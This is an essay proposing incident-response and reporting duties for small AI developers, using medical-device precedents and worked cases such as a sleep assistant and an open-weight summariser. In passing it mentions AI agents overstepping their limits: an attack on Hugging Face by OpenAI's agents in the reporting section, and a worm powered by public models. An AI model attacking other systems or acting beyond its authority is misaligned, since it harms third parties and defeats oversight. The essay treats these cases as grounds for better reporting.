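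A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model before release, and the models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable, so a compute threshold lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. But it would miss the invoice-agent start-up, which rents its model, even though its agent can pay suppliers. Matias and Zhang, who criticise such thresholds, cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

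The number of users shows how far a fault can spread, which headcount does not, but it doesn't measure how dangerous each use is. If a writing tool edits a million documents a day and one edit in 100 million leads to serious harm, there will be about four cases a year. If a dosing assistant with 400 users has 1,200 conversations a day and one in 20,000 leads to serious harm, there will be about 22. A threshold of 10,000 users would probably cover the writing tool but would miss the dosing assistant.

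Possible harm is the criterion that best fits the purpose of a safety rule. Its weakness is that regulators often judge a product by the purpose its maker declares. The sleep company sells relaxation and general advice, so a rule for medical products would probably not cover it, even if 2% of its conversations were about medicines.

A sensible rule would therefore base response duties on what a product does and how many people it reaches. Compute is a reasonable trigger for duties about catastrophic risks. Small firms should be allowed to comply in easier ways, such as by filing simpler forms or hiring outside help, but they should still have to stop a product that is hurting people.

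### What small developers' advocates want

ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology firms, told NIST that programmes often implicitly exclude small firms by assuming "hyperscale capacity or extensive administrative resources". As evidence, it cites a Reuters report that the US defence department's cybersecurity certification had led some small suppliers to leave the industry or consider leaving, because of high compliance costs, a shortage of auditors and uncertainty.

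This is good evidence that security rules can drive out small firms, but those suppliers faced an expensive certification scheme with too few auditors. The minimum for small AI developers should therefore be measures they can carry out and demonstrate themselves, without buying a certificate.

ACT accepts a baseline that most developers could meet, with stricter expectations for agents that have more authority. It would assess an agent by the actions it can take, the limits on its environment, its access to tools and data, human oversight, and the documents that support safe use and incident response.

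These criteria closely resemble those of Matias and Zhang, who want regulators to consider autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a system operates. The two sides differ more on whether requirements should be mandatory, since ACT was commenting on voluntary guidance and Matias and Zhang on a state law. Such criteria are harder to measure than compute, but a developer can list an agent's permissions in an hour and update the list when they change.

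Some investors also want lighter rules for start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, has campaigned since 2024 for what it calls "Little Tech". It wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models. That approach would exempt a start-up that only trains a model, but not the sleep company, which uses AI to advise the public about medicines.

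In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings NIST received, more than 80 of them substantive, and found that only ACT had directly raised the effect on competition. They take the concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem yet, because the companies involved work on many different parts of the technology and none could easily shape the rules to suit itself. This answers the fear that large firms will write the rules, but not ACT's concern about cost, because a rule that no large firm influenced could still be too expensive for a five-person firm.

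Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. Courts may treat them as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may copy them into their own terms. Even voluntary guidance therefore needs a version for small firms. Otherwise, a five-person developer could follow every step that makes sense for its product and still look negligent when judged against a list written for Microsoft.

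### Which events to report to an authority

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. They also found that few systems combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report.

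GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses, according to Hoefer. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing, and the potential volume of near misses is a reason to agree with it on this point. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At the top of that range, an update to the sleep assistant that hurt six people a day would also cause 1,800 near misses a day. Reporting them at 15 minutes each would take 450 hours of staff time a day.

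A monthly count of the company's known near misses, grouped by type, would preserve much of the value with little effort. The company should also use the near misses itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy internal channels for reporting them and a routine for turning them into new tests and product changes.

Voluntary reporting to outsiders works only if firms take part. The US aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Participation could easily be just as low among small AI developers, since they compete fiercely and many have no contact with a safety agency.

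Legal protection might encourage more developers to report incidents. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms that disclose near misses protection from liability, or credit from regulators for good faith. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation law, which combines mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. Any protection should cover the report but leave the company's logs available as evidence, because an injured user could need them to prove a case.

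There is some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. However, identity theft is a different problem from bad medical advice, and Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis for AI.

The trigger needs to be specific. Wei and Heim describe car makers that exploited vague US rules by denying that a fault was a defect or that it concerned safety. For AI products, a clear trigger would be a death or hospital admission that the product may have contributed to. The sleep company could apply that test to an email in a few minutes. Intrusions need their own trigger, because they can be serious even when nobody is injured. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena,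 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

### Medical devices as a precedent

Most US medical device companies have fewer than 50 employees, yet they have the same core duties as larger ones to handle complaints and report serious injuries. These duties are therefore workable for small companies, although many device firms perform them badly.

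Regulators help small manufacturers in other ways. In the United States, a device maker with sales of up to $100 million pays a quarter of the standard FDA fee for most applications. EU law requires device makers to employ a qualified person responsible for compliance, but lets micro and small firms use an outside expert who is always available to them. An AI rule could likewise let small developers, such as a two-person start-up, share an incident lead's deputy with other firms, provided the deputy had the access needed to switch the product off.

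The best-known evidence on cost and market entry concerns approval before sale, a much heavier burden than handling complaints. In a 2010 survey of medical device firms, Makower and colleagues estimated that bringing a low- to moderate-risk device to the US market cost an average of about $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-related work. The device industry supported the survey and had an interest in a high figure. In 2017, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent 34% longer in approval than later ones, and that small firms were less likely to be first.

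Stern also found that approval was faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines. This supports ACT's view that uncertainty itself burdens small firms, and it is a reason to prefer a short, specific list of requirements to a general duty to have "adequate" procedures. Neither study shows how much complaint duties alone discourage new firms.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. A purely voluntary reporting system for injuries caused by AI might therefore miss most of what developers learn.

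The comparison with devices has limits. A device has a declared purpose and usually changes slowly, while users can ask a chatbot about anything and its developer may update it every week. A device maker has to manufacture and ship each unit, so it has time to build a complaints department as sales grow, whereas an app can gain a million users in a month. A publisher of open weights may have no relationship with the people its model affects. These differences are reasons to copy the duties on complaints, injuries and corrections, but not the approval process or the full paperwork for corrective action.

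### What each partner can enforce

Business partners can also set minimum requirements, and can often act faster than regulators, though each partner controls only part of the problem.

| Party | Strongest measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Fines and orders to withdraw a product | Usually learns about a small firm only after harm |
| Upstream provider | Cutting off access to the model | Cannot see what happened to the user, and cannot cut off downloaded weights |
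| Cloud host | Suspending the servers | Shuts down the whole product and cannot easily judge its answers |
| App store | Removing the app | Has no control over websites |
| Insurer | Higher prices, conditions or refusal of cover | Has leverage only if the firm wants insurance |
| Business customer | Contract terms, tests and refusal to buy | A small customer has little bargaining power |
| Government purchaser | One clause for many suppliers | Covers only what the government buys |

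Upstream providers set rules for risky uses, but these often cover the product's answers more than how the developer responds to complaints. For example, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review medical guidance before consumers received it. This requirement did not cover wellness advice, including advice on sleep. A provider could add a simple condition for developers of consumer products, such as having a working safety contact that the provider tests once a year.

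Lawmakers have also considered imposing duties on cloud hosts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have covered companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers. Hosts are well placed to stop an agent that is attacking other computers, but they would struggle to notice a model giving the wrong drug dose.

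Insurers could reward firms that can show a tested off switch, and Hoefer expects incident records to help insurers learn which controls reduce risk. However, since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI harm has little reason to check how a firm handles such harm. A start-up should read its policy before assuming the insurer will pay or help.

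The most detailed new contract terms come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. The final clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026, is narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data.

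A supplier must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. It must also pass the requirements on to subcontractors that develop, run or monitor the model, and keep evidence that it checked them. The clause overrides the supplier's terms of service where they conflict.

Small firms should expect to encounter this clause. In October 2026, the Maryland company (US)AI became the first small business to sign a direct contract under OneGov, GSA's programme for buying software for the whole government (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). A nine-person firm that rents its model may need written commitments from an upstream provider hundreds of times its size, and will depend on that provider wanting federal business enough to offer them as standard.

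Industry comments changed the clause. In August, PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said the duties to pass terms on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable and asked for a phased timetable. The final version dropped the duty to pass on some requirements about the origin and ownership of open models. But the relief Wiley describes covers fully open models and open-source components. The clause defines open-weight models separately, as those whose training code and data are not public, so many popular models may not qualify.

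Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also reported that the text included changes industry groups had requested. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause took effect within about three weeks of its release, leaving small suppliers little time to renegotiate their own contracts.

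The clause is a poor model for harm to users because its purpose is to protect government data. If the sleep company supplied its app to a federal agency, a leak of employees' conversations could require a notice within 72 hours. A dangerous answer to one of those employees probably would not. A buyer that wants to cover both could add two sentences to its contract:

> The supplier will show us once a year that it can switch off or restrict the product within one hour. It will tell us within 24 hours of learning that the product may have seriously hurt someone or exposed our data.

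### Six requirements for every developer

Every developer that offers an AI product to the public or to other businesses should be able to meet the six requirements in the table. The last column shows what is supported by evidence and what is a judgement.

| Requirement | What would satisfy it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A monitored contact | A person reads safety messages every working day | Evidence that people notice failures monitors miss; the frequency is a judgement |
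| A named decision-maker | A lead and a deputy have written authority to switch the product off | Judgement, supported by practitioners' advice and EU device law |
| A tested way to stop or restrict the product | Someone who did not build the control uses it on a test copy every quarter | Cases in which missing controls allowed or prolonged harm; the interval is a judgement |
| Records of versions and complaints | A dated list of changes, and a file of harm reports with the decision on each | Device law is a precedent; the benefit for AI products is a judgement |
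| A notification list | Names, deadlines and a way to message users, all on one page | Evidence that breach reporting reduces harm; the list itself is a judgement |
| A written review | One page after each serious incident, with a date for checking the fix | Device law and software practice are precedents; the benefit is a judgement |

The first requirement has the strongest evidence, though most of it comes from a large cloud provider. The list as a whole is a judgement, and the main reason for it is that one missing item can make the others ineffective.

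A five-person firm might need two days for the off switch, one for the records and two for everything else. An hour a week of upkeep would bring the first year's total to about 90 hours, or 1% of the firm's working time. These are estimates, and a firm with tangled software could need much longer to build the switch. The list doesn't require a certificate, a published safety framework or a night shift.

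Other duties should depend on the product.

| If the product | The developer should also |
|---|---|
| Advises on health, or talks with children or people in distress | Answer urgent reports at any hour, or disable the risky function when nobody is on duty; test known dangerous questions before each release; report deaths and hospital admissions to an authority |
| Can spend money, delete data or send messages | Require approval for actions nobody can reverse; log every action; keep a backup the agent cannot reach |
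| Has more than 10,000 daily users, or other developers build on it | Release updates in stages; count complaints by version every month; let an outsider test its response once a year |

The threshold of 10,000 users is a judgement based on how many people a fault could harm before anyone responds. If each user has three conversations a day and a fault harms someone in one conversation in 20,000, about three people will be hurt over a weekend when nobody is monitoring the product. A product can pass the threshold suddenly, so its developer could have 90 days to meet the extra duties. The duties for dangerous products should apply from the first day, because patients need the same protection whether there are 400 of them or 40,000.

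Legislators should make the six requirements law for products in the first two rows of the table. App stores and customers can require them by contract for other products, so that the government doesn't need to set up an inspectorate for products such as spelling checkers. The FRONTIER Act would leave room for such state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting, but still let states regulate companies that deploy AI.

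### A writing tool with five staff

A five-person firm rents a model and sells a tool that corrects business letters. It has 6,000 daily users, so it has to meet only the six requirements. One founder is the incident lead and another is the deputy. The firm's off switch disables the model's suggestions but leaves an ordinary spelling checker running, so a false alarm causes customers little disruption.

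The firm's most likely serious incident is a leak of confidential drafts. Messages to its security address should reach a founder's phone, even at weekends, while complaints about writing quality can wait until Monday. A 24-hour rota would exhaust five people and prevent little harm. The firm's notification list should include the data protection authority, the model's provider, the cloud host and two large customers whose contracts set notification deadlines.

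Suppose the firm then adds an agent that sends the finished letters from users' email accounts. Headcount, training compute and user numbers stay the same, but a fault can now send a confidential contract to the wrong company. The duties for agents should begin with that release. The firm could comply by asking users to approve each letter and its recipient, and by logging everything sent.

### The sleep company

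The sleep company's assistant discusses medicines, talks with people in distress and has 40,000 daily users, so the company should have to meet all six requirements as well as the extra duties for health advice and for wide reach. Having only 14 staff doesn't justify an exemption, but the company can comply by restricting the assistant on nights when no engineer is available.

The company already has the most important pieces, including a lead and deputy, a severity scale, version records and a test for the faulty leaflet's dose. It would need to add monthly complaint counts and a yearly outside test. Drills take 56 hours a year, and the outside test would take another 12. If the counts took four hours a month and six incidents a year needed a full 28-hour review, the total would be 284 hours a year, or about 1% of staff time. Being on call would still be the larger burden.

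The company can't meet its duty to report hospital admissions on its own, because there may be no authority responsible for receiving the reports. Legislators would have to name one, preferably a consumer safety agency that already handles injuries from ordinary products. Until then, the company can record the same information in its complaint file and report it to the hotel chain under their contract.

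### A small publisher of open weights

Three researchers publish an open-weight model that summarises doctors' notes. People have downloaded it 30,000 times, and 900 of them left an email address. A clinic reports that the summaries sometimes drop the word "not", so that "not safe with penicillin" becomes "safe with penicillin".

The publisher can meet the six requirements in modified form. It needs a safety contact on the download page, someone with authority to remove the files, a record of each version, and a tested way to post a warning and email the 900 people. Because other developers build on the model, it should also offer new versions through its own hosted service for a few weeks before releasing the weights. It can count complaints by version but not users, since one download may serve a whole hospital and another may never be run.

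Matias and Zhang's proposal to spread reporting along the supply chain fits this case better than exempting the publisher or requiring it to stop every copy. The publisher should have to warn the developers it can reach, and the company that built the clinic's software should have to switch off the summaries. An exemption would leave the clinic with nowhere to send its report and other clinics without a warning. Requiring the publisher to stop every copy would amount to a ban, because nobody could comply.
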